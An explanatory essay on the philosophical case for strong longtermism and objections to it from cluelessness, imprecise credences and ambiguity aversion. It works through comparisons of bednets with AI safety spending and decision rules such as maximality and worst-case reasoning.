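# Greaves and MacAskill on imprecise credences, ambiguity aversion and strong longtermism

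## What does strong longtermism claim, and why might unclear probabilities threaten it?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. Longtermists point out that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while the Earth may stay habitable for humans for another billion, so the people alive now could be a tiny fraction of all who will ever live. Strong longtermism adds that, in the most important choices people face today, effects on the far future matter most. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the best-known defence of this stronger view in a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists the paper and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* as the canonical statements of longtermism.

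The defence depends on probabilities for events that have no track record. Some critics conclude that nobody should hold exact degrees of belief about such events. If so, it may be indeterminate whether far-future effects dominate. Others hold that a rational person avoids options with unclear probabilities, and so favours charities with measured, near-term results.

### The thesis

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) distinguish axiological strong longtermism, a claim about how good the available options are, from deontic strong longtermism, a claim about what people ought to do. They derive the deontic claim from the axiological one and a premise about how duties respond to very high stakes. Doubts about probabilities therefore affect the axiological claim first.

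That thesis has two clauses, both restricted to the most important decisions facing agents today:

- (i) any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future;
- (ii) any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, for example 100 years after the decision. The decisions in question are how a society or an individual spends money when free to choose any cause, and how an individual chooses a career. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time is wasted, and they judge options by their prospects given the information available at the time, whatever the eventual outcome. They can grant that saving a life from malaria is a large near-term benefit, since they claim that much larger benefits are available.

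Greaves and MacAskill derive both clauses from an intermediate claim, the benefit ratio. According to this claim, the largest far-future benefit that an agent can secure without net harm in the near term is many times the largest near-future benefit available. Suppose these benefits are 100 units and 1 unit respectively. The best option overall is then worth at least 100 units. If a near-best option is one that achieves at least 90 per cent of the maximum, it must be worth at least 90 units. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future, which establishes clause (ii). Among options that do no net near-term harm, the largest possible far-future benefit is 100 units. A near-best option achieves at least 89 of them, which establishes clause (i) with a slightly looser threshold of 89 per cent.

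### The arithmetic of 2021

The argument now depends on the size of the ratio, which depends on probabilities. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. An option's expected value is the average of the values it might produce, each weighted by the credence that it will occur. For most of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill assume that expected value is the right measure and that value is total welfare, though they argue that their argument still holds under several alternatives to both assumptions.

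Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for the near future is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They leave out any long-run consequences of the nets.

To assess the far future, Greaves and MacAskill need the expected number of future people, which depends mostly on scenarios with very large populations. Suppose one starts by assuming 10 billion people per century for one million years. A 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1 per cent credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Greaves and MacAskill work with three estimates. The main one is 10²⁴ future lives, which they regard as a minimum for any reasonable view. The low one, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a credence of one in a billion that humanity settles the solar system. The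 restricted one, 10¹⁴, assumes 10 billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, with no space settlement and no digital minds.

Their strongest example is spending on the safety of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly exceed human performance in almost every domain. They put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century at 0.1 per cent or more. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives an absolute reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A $100 donation is one ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it buys a reduction of one in a trillion. That reduction is worth a trillion lives if the future would hold 10²⁴ lives, and 100 if it would hold 10¹⁴.

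The paper makes similar calculations for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics. In expected lives per $100, the results are these:

| Option | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
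| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger estimates, every far-future option beats bednets. On the smallest, AI safety is the only option still available that does, by a factor of 4,000, while pandemic preparedness falls just short. NASA's Spaceguard Survey also beat them, at 0.05 lives per $100, but that opportunity is gone because the survey had found most of the large near-Earth asteroids by 2012. The paper also uses the AI example to address views in population ethics on which it is no great loss if people never come to exist, so preventing extinction does little good. An AI takeover could instead leave a vast population living badly, which is a loss on almost any view.

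The AI row has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of such work. Their 0.1 per cent risk is a deliberately cautious reading of expert opinion, which they report as mostly between 1 and 10 per cent, and the 1 per cent reduction in that risk from spending $1 billion is only their own estimate. These judgments date from 2021, when the one major foundation with a focus on the area spent under $30 million a year on it, and they call that neglect crucial to their argument. Readers who distrust astronomical population figures therefore have to rely on the paper's least well-supported probability, because using the comparatively firm asteroid figures means accepting at least the middle population estimate.

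Nobody knows whether the AI figure of one in a trillion is right. This problem is different from what Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism, the worry that expected value gives tiny chances of enormous payoffs too much influence. A tiny chance could raise that worry even if it were known exactly.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Expected value is meant to handle uncertainty, so uncertainty about the far future is not by itself an objection to strong longtermism. An objection has to identify a more specific problem, and Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) draws the relevant distinction.

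Greaves's first case is someone who pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause slightly delays other pedestrians, who delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants, and the consequences of that dwarf the good of one safe crossing. Greaves denies that such effects fade over time, and also that they cancel out in fact. If each effect is an independent step up or down of equal size, the expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps of one unit it is about 80 units.

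In cases of simple cluelessness, on Greaves's account, the unforeseeable effects of an agent's options cancel out in expected value. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The agent has equal credence in the two stories, so their contributions sum to zero and she can decide on the foreseeable effects alone.

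James Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to draw a book of unknown colour from a shelf, splitting the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a credence of one half, while splitting them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. She argues that ordinary statistical reasoning, including the reasoning behind medical trials, needs some version of the principle, and that the paired stories about the old lady are as clear a case for it as one could find. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim replies that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she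 allows.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one option to be systematically better, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bednets. Preventing a child's death changes the size of the population, both directly and through later births and fertility rates. The effects on other people may exceed the benefit to the child, and whether they are good or bad depends in part on whether the world has too many people or too few. Unlike the two dictator stories, the arguments on that question are not symmetrical, and no sensible principle requires an agent to have a credence of one half whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

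Greaves and MacAskill can therefore dismiss simple cluelessness quickly. Their case for funding AI safety depends on the work having its intended effect, not on which unusually good or bad person happens to be born centuries from now. They think it too pessimistic to insist that success is no likelier than harm. That seems right as far as it goes, because with so many lives at stake, the expected benefit is large even if success is only very slightly likelier than harm. But this reasoning does not answer the objection from complex cluelessness, which comes from a critic who sees serious reasons on both sides and cannot say whether success or harm is likelier.

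### How the objections entered the text

The first version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (September 2019), had no section on cluelessness or imprecise credences. It defined the axiological thesis differently, as the claim that in a wide class of decisions, the best option belongs to a fairly small set of those with the best very long-run effects. It assumed 10¹⁵ expected future people. It discussed ambiguity in only one paragraph, at the end of section 4.5. There Greaves and MacAskill conceded that far-future projects involve a good deal of ambiguity, but replied that bednets do too once their long-run effects are considered, and that it matters whether an agent dislikes ambiguity in the state of the world or in the difference that he or she makes.

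The June 2021 revision changed the definition to the two clauses above. In *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, the Global Priorities Institute (2021) also listed among the main changes fuller empirical detail on existential risk, a new section on fanaticism and another, section 7, on cluelessness. In 2025 the paper appeared as the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad for Oxford University Press. The chapter still discusses unawareness in section 7.2 and arbitrariness in section 7.3. It also repeats, almost word for word, the 2021 passage on would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity because the value of science had not occurred to them.

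The medieval example illustrates a worry about considerations that nobody has yet thought of. Greaves and MacAskill treat these as one more source of uncertainty, which the calculation can cover with a catch-all possibility. They separately identify three objections that arise from how little evidence there is about the known considerations.

### Arbitrary numbers, imprecise credences, ambiguity

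The mildest objection is that the credences, though exact, are arbitrary. If rationality permits almost any figure for the effect of AI safety spending, the argument is little more than a report of two philosophers' opinions. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, but they respond that credences can be unreasonable even when no conclusive argument refutes them. They admit that the issue is contentious.

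A more radical critic denies that an agent should have exact credences here. Philosophers represent imprecise credences with a set of probability functions, called the agent's representor. On this view, when the evidence does not favour one function over another, the agent should keep both in the set. Greaves and MacAskill pair each probability function with a value function, so that their representor also covers unclear values.

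Decisions then need a new rule. Under the maximality rule, the one most often at issue, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected value on every function in the representor, and an option is permissible if no other is preferred to it. Suppose that safety spending saves 100 expected lives per $100 on one function and 0.01 on another, while bednets save 0.025 on both. Neither option does better on both functions, so the agent may choose either. The options are not equally good, however, because if they were, raising the bednet figure to 0.026 would make the agent prefer bednets, and it does not. Greaves calls the maximality rule the liberal criterion. She also describes a restrictive criterion, which permits an option only if no alternative does better on any function, and which would forbid both options in the example. Under a third criterion, it may be indeterminate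 whether an option is permissible.

The axiological thesis of strong longtermism is not determinately true if every reasonable representor contains at least one probability function on which far-future projects do no better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable representor contains such a function. Andreas Mogensen has used the same framework to reach a broader conclusion about comparing charities.

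The remaining objection appeals to ambiguity aversion, a preference, other things equal, for gambles whose probabilities the evidence fixes more firmly. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard illustration, from 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people offered a prize for drawing a named colour strictly prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour is named. No single credence about the second urn fits that pattern, because one would have to think that red and black each have a chance below one half there, and the two chances must add up to 1.

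Bednets look like the first urn and AI safety like the second, so an ambiguity-averse donor might favour bednets even when a best-guess calculation favours AI safety. An agent with imprecise credences who keeps every possible proportion of the second urn in the representor and follows the maximality rule has no preference between the urns and may bet on either, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent prefers the first. Imprecise credences could therefore at most leave a donor free to choose bednets over AI safety, but ambiguity aversion could require that choice if it is rational and applies to the good that one's own donation does. Greaves and MacAskill contest both conditions.

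## How does Mogensen argue that we cannot rank charities by the good they do?

Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses imprecise credences to argue that a donor who cares only about the good of everyone, counted impartially, need not prefer either the Against Malaria Foundation or the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bednets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for just under $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The comparison looks easy, and the philosopher Peter Singer holds that anyone who wants to do the most good should give to the bednets. Mogensen's paper later appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly* as Mogensen (2021).

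The argument has three premises:

- On every reasonable probability function, long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts.
- The evidence about those effects is too poor for precise credences, and a rational donor's representor is wide enough to include at least one function that favours Make-A-Wish.
- The maximality rule is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out as the right rule for such a donor.

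If all three are true, nobody is in a position to say that rationality requires an impartial donor to choose the bednets.

### Why the life saved does not settle the matter

Long-run effects dominate because so many people may live in the future. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ expected lives, a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of human extinction is worth 10,000 lives, while a $4,500 donation to bednets directly saves one. A change of 10⁻²⁴ would match that one life. On their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, the break-even change rises to 10⁻¹⁴, which is still only 1/4,500 of the reduction in risk they expect from spending $4,500 on AI safety. The premise therefore holds even on modest population figures, provided that bednets make at least a tiny difference to the chance of extinction.

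Mogensen thinks that saving children's lives presumably affects population size, but he finds conflicting evidence about the direction. When fewer children die, the population grows unless births fall. Parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer, and many studies find that this drop in births fully offsets the deaths averted. Others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies range from comparisons between countries to quasi-experiments, and each has its own weaknesses, so it is hard to know which to trust.

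Suppose a donor knew that bednets raise the population. A larger population strains the natural world and drives species extinct, but it also contains more potential inventors, and historical data link larger populations with faster innovation. Philosophers disagree about whether extra lives worth living make the world better in themselves, and economists disagree about whether reducing malaria speeds up growth. The environment and the pace of technology both affect the risk of human extinction. If just one of these effects runs in the opposite direction, the conclusion about the donation can change from good to bad, or from bad to good.

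Suppose the donor's representor includes one function on which the bednets lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, relative to the Make-A-Wish gift, and another on which they raise it by 10⁻²⁰. If we count the child saved and ignore the value of the wish, the advantage of the bednets ranges from −9,999 to +10,001 lives. If the charity saved two children for the same money, the range would be −9,998 to +10,002. Better estimates of lives saved per dollar cannot settle which gift does more good, which is why Mogensen says that his objection does not depend on doubts about the details of such estimates.

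### Three rules for imprecise credences

Mogensen compares three rules that such a donor might follow. Here EVₚ(a) stands for the expected value of option a on the probability function p:

- Under the **maximality rule**, a is permissible unless some one alternative b has EVₚ(b) > EVₚ(a) for every p in the representor.
- Under the **liberal rule**, a is permissible only if there is some p in the representor for which EVₚ(a) ≥ EVₚ(b) for every alternative b. (Greaves used the word "liberal" for the maximality rule.)
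- Under the **worst-case rule**, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, a is permissible only if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the lowest expected value of every alternative.

Three invented options and two probability functions are enough to separate them:

| Option | Value on p | Value on q | Maximality | Liberal | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 4 | permitted | forbidden | required |
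| Left | 10 | 0 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Right | 0 | 10 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

Mogensen admits that it is awkward for the maximality rule to permit Steady, which is not the best option on either function. He thinks the liberal rule has worse problems. It permits Steady when either Left or Right is the only alternative, but forbids it when both are available. The verdict therefore cannot come from comparing the options two at a time.

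Mogensen's other objection to the liberal rule uses another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Any probability function that ranks red above black gives black a probability below one third and yellow a probability above one third, so it ranks "red or yellow" above "black or yellow". No function therefore supports both of the popular choices. Mogensen counts this against the liberal rule and in favour of the maximality rule, which permits the pair. The example supports his case less than he suggests, because the two rules agree about each choice taken on its own, and neither produces the strict preference for known odds that people report.

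The worst-case rule does produce that preference, but Mogensen rejects the rule as a requirement because it makes everyone act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. It can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

The maximality and liberal rules give the same answer when there are only two charities to choose from, so Mogensen's main conclusion does not depend on which rule is right. They can differ when there are more. For example, on a function where bednets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. Suppose that on each function that counts against bednets, some specialist charity, not necessarily the same one each time, does more good than Make-A-Wish. Make-A-Wish is then never the best option, so the liberal rule forbids it. The maximality rule still permits it unless a single charity does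 better on every function. Mogensen doubts that any family planning programmes have solid enough evidence and few enough side effects to do more good than Make-A-Wish on such functions, but he leaves the question open.

A donor persuaded that the long run dominates could instead fund work aimed at the long run, such as reducing the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens or AI. Mogensen gives this option only three short paragraphs, and his argument here is much less developed than his case about bednets. He argues that there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and that we should not expect any, because the effects unfold over periods too long to observe. Donors therefore have to rely on intuitive conjecture, which he says has a poor record wherever anyone can check it. He expects that the maximality rule will not make such projects obligatory, but he calls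 for further study. Whether his argument defeats strong longtermism is a separate question.

### What Mogensen concedes

Mogensen says that he cannot prove that a rational donor's representor must include a function favouring Make-A-Wish. A proof would need a theory of which functions belong in a representor, and he knows of no workable one. Roger White formulated a simple candidate, on which credences should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The coin's bias could be almost anything, yet the right credence that it will land on a given side is exactly one half. Even with the correct theory, people might not know exactly what their evidence is, or therefore which functions it admits.

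The premise therefore rests largely on intuition. Mogensen thinks this intuition is strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while giving due weight to both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty. He compares this to sceptical challenges in philosophy that people cannot answer but do not accept. The 2026 essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* turns the comparison into an objection, arguing that anyone who gave up every belief they could not prove to a determined sceptic would have almost no beliefs left. This weakens the demand for proof, but a donor cannot use it to decide which of the conflicting population studies to believe.

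### Elga's two bets

A more direct objection is that rational credences are never imprecise. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets on whether it will rain as a test case. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The agent cares only about money, knows that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, and learns nothing about the weather in between.

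If the agent's credence in rain is x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every credence is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so anyone with a precise credence will take at least one bet. If the agent's credence is instead imprecise and ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value on some of the agent's credence functions and a negative one on others. The maximality rule then permits the agent to refuse bet A and then bet B, and so to miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

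Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would do this, and he finds no acceptable rule to prevent it. A rule requiring people to bet according to the midpoint of their range would fix exact odds, and if evidence can fix exact odds, there is little reason to deny that it can fix exact credences. A rule against irrational sequences of choices would forbid refusing bet B after refusing bet A, but allow refusing bet B when it is the only offer. Yet the money at stake in bet B is the same in both cases, and the agent cares only about money.

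In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that an agent who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will not refuse both bets. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, since a sure $5 is better than risking an expected loss. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B, whose worst expected value is −$7.50. Her first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets. Thinking ahead does not help under the maximality rule, because the rule leaves her later choice open and she cannot predict it. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) doubts that it helps even under the worst-case rule, since people with imprecise credences typically bet one way or the other on a whim.

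Defenders of imprecision have questioned Elga's principle. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga offers no argument for the principle beyond inviting readers to share his reaction. The agent also never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither. If she did, the maximality rule would forbid taking neither, which is $5 worse on every probability function. The problem arises only when she chooses in two stages, so Mogensen can reply that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice is permissible. Mahtani regards rules about plans and sequences as the most likely solution, though Elga's objection to them still needs an answer.

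Even if Elga's argument succeeded completely, it would not restore the usual ranking of charities. He explicitly allows that the same evidence may permit several precise credences. One donor could then be sure enough that bednets lower the risk of extinction to rank them far above Make-A-Wish, while another with the same evidence could rank them far below it. Elga's argument would require each donor to have a ranking, but it would not give either of them better grounds for it.

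### Credences that would shift with more thought

Gregory Lewis (2021), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, also keeps precise credences, but agrees with Mogensen that assigning a number and moving on misses something. Lewis thinks it misses the distinction between resilient credences, which further inquiry would not change, and fragile ones, which it would. Nobody could ever work out which way of crossing the road leads to better descendants, so there is no point in trying. It is also very hard to say whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future, but a week or a decade of study would probably change one's best estimate. Lewis calls this fragility complex cluelessness, and he proposes more investigation of the questions with the most at stake.

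Lewis has two main complaints about the alternative. Under the maximality rule, a single function that ranks two options differently from all the others is enough to leave them unranked, even though people usually have some sense of which functions are more reasonable. Imprecise credences can also fail to respond to evidence. If a representor contains every possible view about a coin's bias, then after any number of tosses it still contains functions that put the chance of heads near 0 and others near 1. Similarly, a string of studies showing that bednets increase the population might never bring all the functions into agreement.

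Lewis cites political forecasting as evidence that precise guesses work. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018. No country did. On the error score he uses, 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. His average is about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. He argues that if hasty guesses about unfamiliar countries beat chance, guesses about the long run probably contain some information too.

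The best answer to this is that political questions get resolved, so people can score forecasters' habits of extrapolation and build up a track record. No one has ever been able to score an answer to a question about effects over thousands of years. Lewis replies, correctly, that forecasters also often have to reason well beyond any relevant statistics, but we know they do this successfully only from questions that were later resolved.

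Lewis and Mogensen disagree less about the charities themselves than their theories suggest. Lewis believes that bednets beat Make-A-Wish, but he says that this belief rests on a lightly held guess that child survival and growth in poor countries tend to improve the long-term future, and very little on the trials showing that bednets save lives. He shares Mogensen's intuition that, if credences are imprecise, the representor is wide enough to block the comparison, but he rejects the imprecision. His account justifies acting on a best guess when nothing better is available, and it gives a strong reason to study long-run effects. However, it also implies that a donor whose guess went the other way would have to favour Make-A-Wish.

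### Degrees of justification

One can also accept imprecise credences but reject the all-or-nothing verdicts of the maximality rule. This idea received new attention when *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays on a related argument by Anthony DiGiovanni. Suppose that an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −1 to +99. The maximality rule treats this the same as a range from −99 to +1. The alternative is to let justification come in degrees. One simple measure divides the midpoint of the range by half its width, which gives 0.98 for the first range and −0.98 for the second. Small pieces of evidence then shift the verdict slightly, whereas under the maximality rule they make no difference until one of them changes the verdict completely.

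This is a serious objection to the maximality rule, but it adds little to the case for the bednets. Their range of −9,999 to +10,001 lives has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 10,000, so the degree of justification is 0.0001. Moving the lower end from −9,999 to −10,002 would make it negative. Nobody can place the ends of the range that accurately, so we still don't know whether the verdict favors the bednets.

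The measure also has its own flaw. Suppose that option A is worth 4, 0 and 0 on three probability functions, and option B is worth 0, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 2 and 0.5, which favours A. Now suppose that background events, which the choice does not affect, add 0, 10 and −10 to both options. The totals become 4, 10 and −10 for A, and 0, 11 and −9 for B, so the midpoints are 0 and 1, which favours B. A defender can say that the comparison should concern total outcomes, but it is hard to see why events that the donor cannot influence should reverse the ranking of two charities.

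Another version of the proposal gives more weight to probability functions that the evidence supports better, which would answer Lewis's complaint about the veto. Elga describes an early model by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin in which each function has a reliability score, and the agent applies the worst-case rule to those that are reliable enough. If the weights were exact, a donor could average all the functions into one, and the credences would be precise. If the evidence supports only a rough ordering, the donor can discard the least plausible functions and see whether the rest agree. For the bednets, they would agree only if every remaining function put any increase in the risk of extinction below 10⁻²⁴, or below 10⁻¹⁴ on the smallest population estimate. The conflicting studies of fertility and population do not come close to showing that.

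## Does the reply to the imprecision objection succeed?

Greaves and MacAskill reply to the imprecision objection by extending their reply to the charge of arbitrariness. In section 7.3 of the 2021 paper, they describe credences on which their case fails and call them unreasonable. The example pessimistically assumes that the future holds 10¹⁴ expected lives, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending removes 0.001 per cent of that chance. The spending then saves 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets.

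In section 7.4, Greaves and MacAskill apply the same judgment to representors. They take no stand on whether rationality permits or requires imprecise credences. They think that no reasonable representor contains a credence function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They admit that this is less clear than the claim about a single precise credence, partly because a representor may include functions that nobody would adopt as a sole guide. They do not mention Mogensen in this section, although his argument for wide representors had already appeared.

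### How small could the benefit be?

Bednets save 250,000 lives per $1 billion. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, spending $1 billion on AI safety saves as many in expectation if it cuts the absolute risk of catastrophe by 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimate of the reduction, one in 100,000, is 4,000 times larger than this threshold. In the case where they say the argument fails, the reduction is one in 10 billion, which is 25 times smaller than the threshold.

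They therefore chose an example well past the point of failure, and rejecting it does not rule out the functions between that point and the example. For instance, with a risk of 0.01 per cent and a proportional cut of 0.0025 per cent, AI safety ties with bednets. The thesis requires far-future benefits to be many times larger, so a tie is not enough. If "many times" means 100 times, $1 billion has to cut the risk by an absolute 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is only 40 times below the conservative estimate.

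On the other hand, the failing case needs all three of its assumptions. With the other two unchanged, $100 saves 0.1 lives if the risk is 0.1 per cent, one life if the proportional cut is 1 per cent, and ten if the future holds 10¹⁸ lives. Each is more than the same money would save through bednets.

Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, lists estimates from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷ for how much $1 million could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the break-even figure for $1 million is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². At the lowest estimate, $100 would save 0.0002 lives, a fifth of the number in the case that Greaves and MacAskill call unreasonable. Tarsney deliberately makes assumptions unfavourable to longtermism and warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously, but he thinks they show how wide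 the plausible range is.

If the future holds 10¹⁸ lives, however, the benefit is 80 times that of bednets even on Tarsney's lowest figure. The size of the benefit therefore depends mostly on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill have a strong case on this point. They put the population of a settled solar system at 10²⁷ lives. To keep the expected total near 10¹⁴, a credence function must assign that scenario a probability below about one in ten trillion, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify a probability that low. Their reply largely succeeds against the worry that the benefit is too small, although it relies on small probabilities of enormous populations, and some people regard that reliance as fanatical.

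### Could the spending do harm?

Every figure so far assumes that the money reduces the risk. Tarsney notes that the change in probability could be negative, but adds that an agent would consider the intervention only if she judged it to be positive. A critic with imprecise credences may be unable to make that judgment.

Suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000 on one probability function and raises it by one in 10 million on another. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, a $100 donation saves 100 lives in expectation on the first function and loses one on the second. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, the donation saves a trillion on the first and loses 10 billion on the second. Assuming a larger future therefore makes a small expected benefit large, but it multiplies the expected loss by the same factor.

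An agent with precise credences can prefer the donation to bednets even if they are only slightly more confident that it will lower the risk than that it will raise it. Suppose the donation will either lower or raise the risk by one in 100,000, and the agent's credence that it will lower the risk is *s*. With 10¹⁴ future lives, donating $100 saves 100 × (2*s* − 1) lives in expectation, which is more than bednets save if *s* exceeds 0.500125. For an agent with imprecise credences to prefer the donation, every function in the representor must give a value of *s* above 0.500125. If *s* ranges from 0.49 to 0.7, the donation's value ranges from −2 to +40 lives, and the comparison with bednets is indeterminate.

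The reply to the imprecision objection requires every reasonable credence function to make success more likely than harm. Greaves and MacAskill come closest to addressing this in section 7.1, where they call it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". But the critic need not insist on that, and only has to maintain that at least one reasonable credence function makes success no more likely than harm.

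The main support for this stronger claim is a common-sense presumption that people who aim at a result usually make it more likely. The presumption is strongest when they can see how they are doing and correct their mistakes. It is weaker when nobody will observe the final outcome for centuries, and weaker still when there are specific ways for the work to backfire. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, collects several from other writers:

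- Research that helps safety more than it helps AI capabilities could still raise the risk, if safety work needs a long sequence of steps that cannot be rushed.
- Techniques for controlling AI systems could speed up the race to build them more than they help to make the systems safe.
- Public tests of AI abilities could help companies improve their models more than they help safety policy.

DiGiovanni offers these as illustrations and is not confident that they require anyone to suspend judgment. Still, they show that the critic can point to more than a bare logical possibility.

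The value of success can also be unclear, since humanity's survival may be bad on some value functions in the representor. AI safety work largely avoids this problem because it can improve a future that will be populated either way. The benefit of tracking asteroids does depend on survival being good, but unlike with AI safety work, it is hard to see how tracking them could backfire by making a collision likelier. None of Greaves and MacAskill's examples clearly avoids both the risk of backfiring and the doubt about whether success would be good.

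MacAskill knew about the problem of direction before the 2021 revision. In August 2019, an Effective Altruism Forum user asked for the best argument against strong longtermism, and MacAskill answered "cluelessness-ish worries" (*Ask Me Anything!*, 2019). He later gave the example of Jane, who is considering a job on an AI safety team. Her credence that taking the job would speed up AI development ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and she is confident that speeding it up would be bad. Under the liberal rule, she may take the job or refuse it. MacAskill concluded that almost every serious option is permissible for a longtermist who has imprecise credences and follows this rule.

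In the same exchange, the researcher Carl Shulman called Jane's interval suspiciously convenient because it is centred exactly on one half. But an interval from 0.45 to 0.7 would leave her in the same position. Shulman also objected that rounding credences into ranges leads to worse predictions. Like Lewis's objection, this one relies on forecasting records, which may provide no evidence about the very long run.

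### Can the thesis be true and give no advice?

If safety work might do harm, something else might do a great deal of good. In this invented example, the figures are lives saved per $100, and bednets have no long-run effects:

| Option | Function p | Function q |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Safety research | 100 | −20 |
| Campaign to slow AI | −20 | 100 |

Safety research is by far the best option on p, and the campaign is by far the best on q. The best option on each function therefore gets its value from the far future, but it is a different option each time. A donor could accept strong longtermism and still not know which project to fund, and each project does serious harm on one of the functions. The maximality rule even permits her to choose bednets, because neither project beats them on both functions.

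Greaves and MacAskill leave open how to evaluate their thesis when credences are imprecise. One method they mention is to test it on each credence function separately and call it determinately true if it holds on all of them. By that method, the thesis is determinately true in the example. Their other suggestion is to define "near-best" for the representor as a whole. If a near-best option has to come close to the maximum on every function, the example has no near-best options, so the thesis, which is a claim about all such options, is trivially true. If every option that the maximality rule permits counts as near-best, then bednets are near-best and the thesis is false.

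The donor could also split her money. If the effects scale with the amount given, giving $50 to each project saves 40 lives on both functions, so the maximality rule forbids bednets. Elliott Thornley uses a more general version of this idea in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). Under standard assumptions, if an action is not best on any function in the representor, some random mixture of other actions does better on every function. Thornley proposes discarding such actions and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one function.

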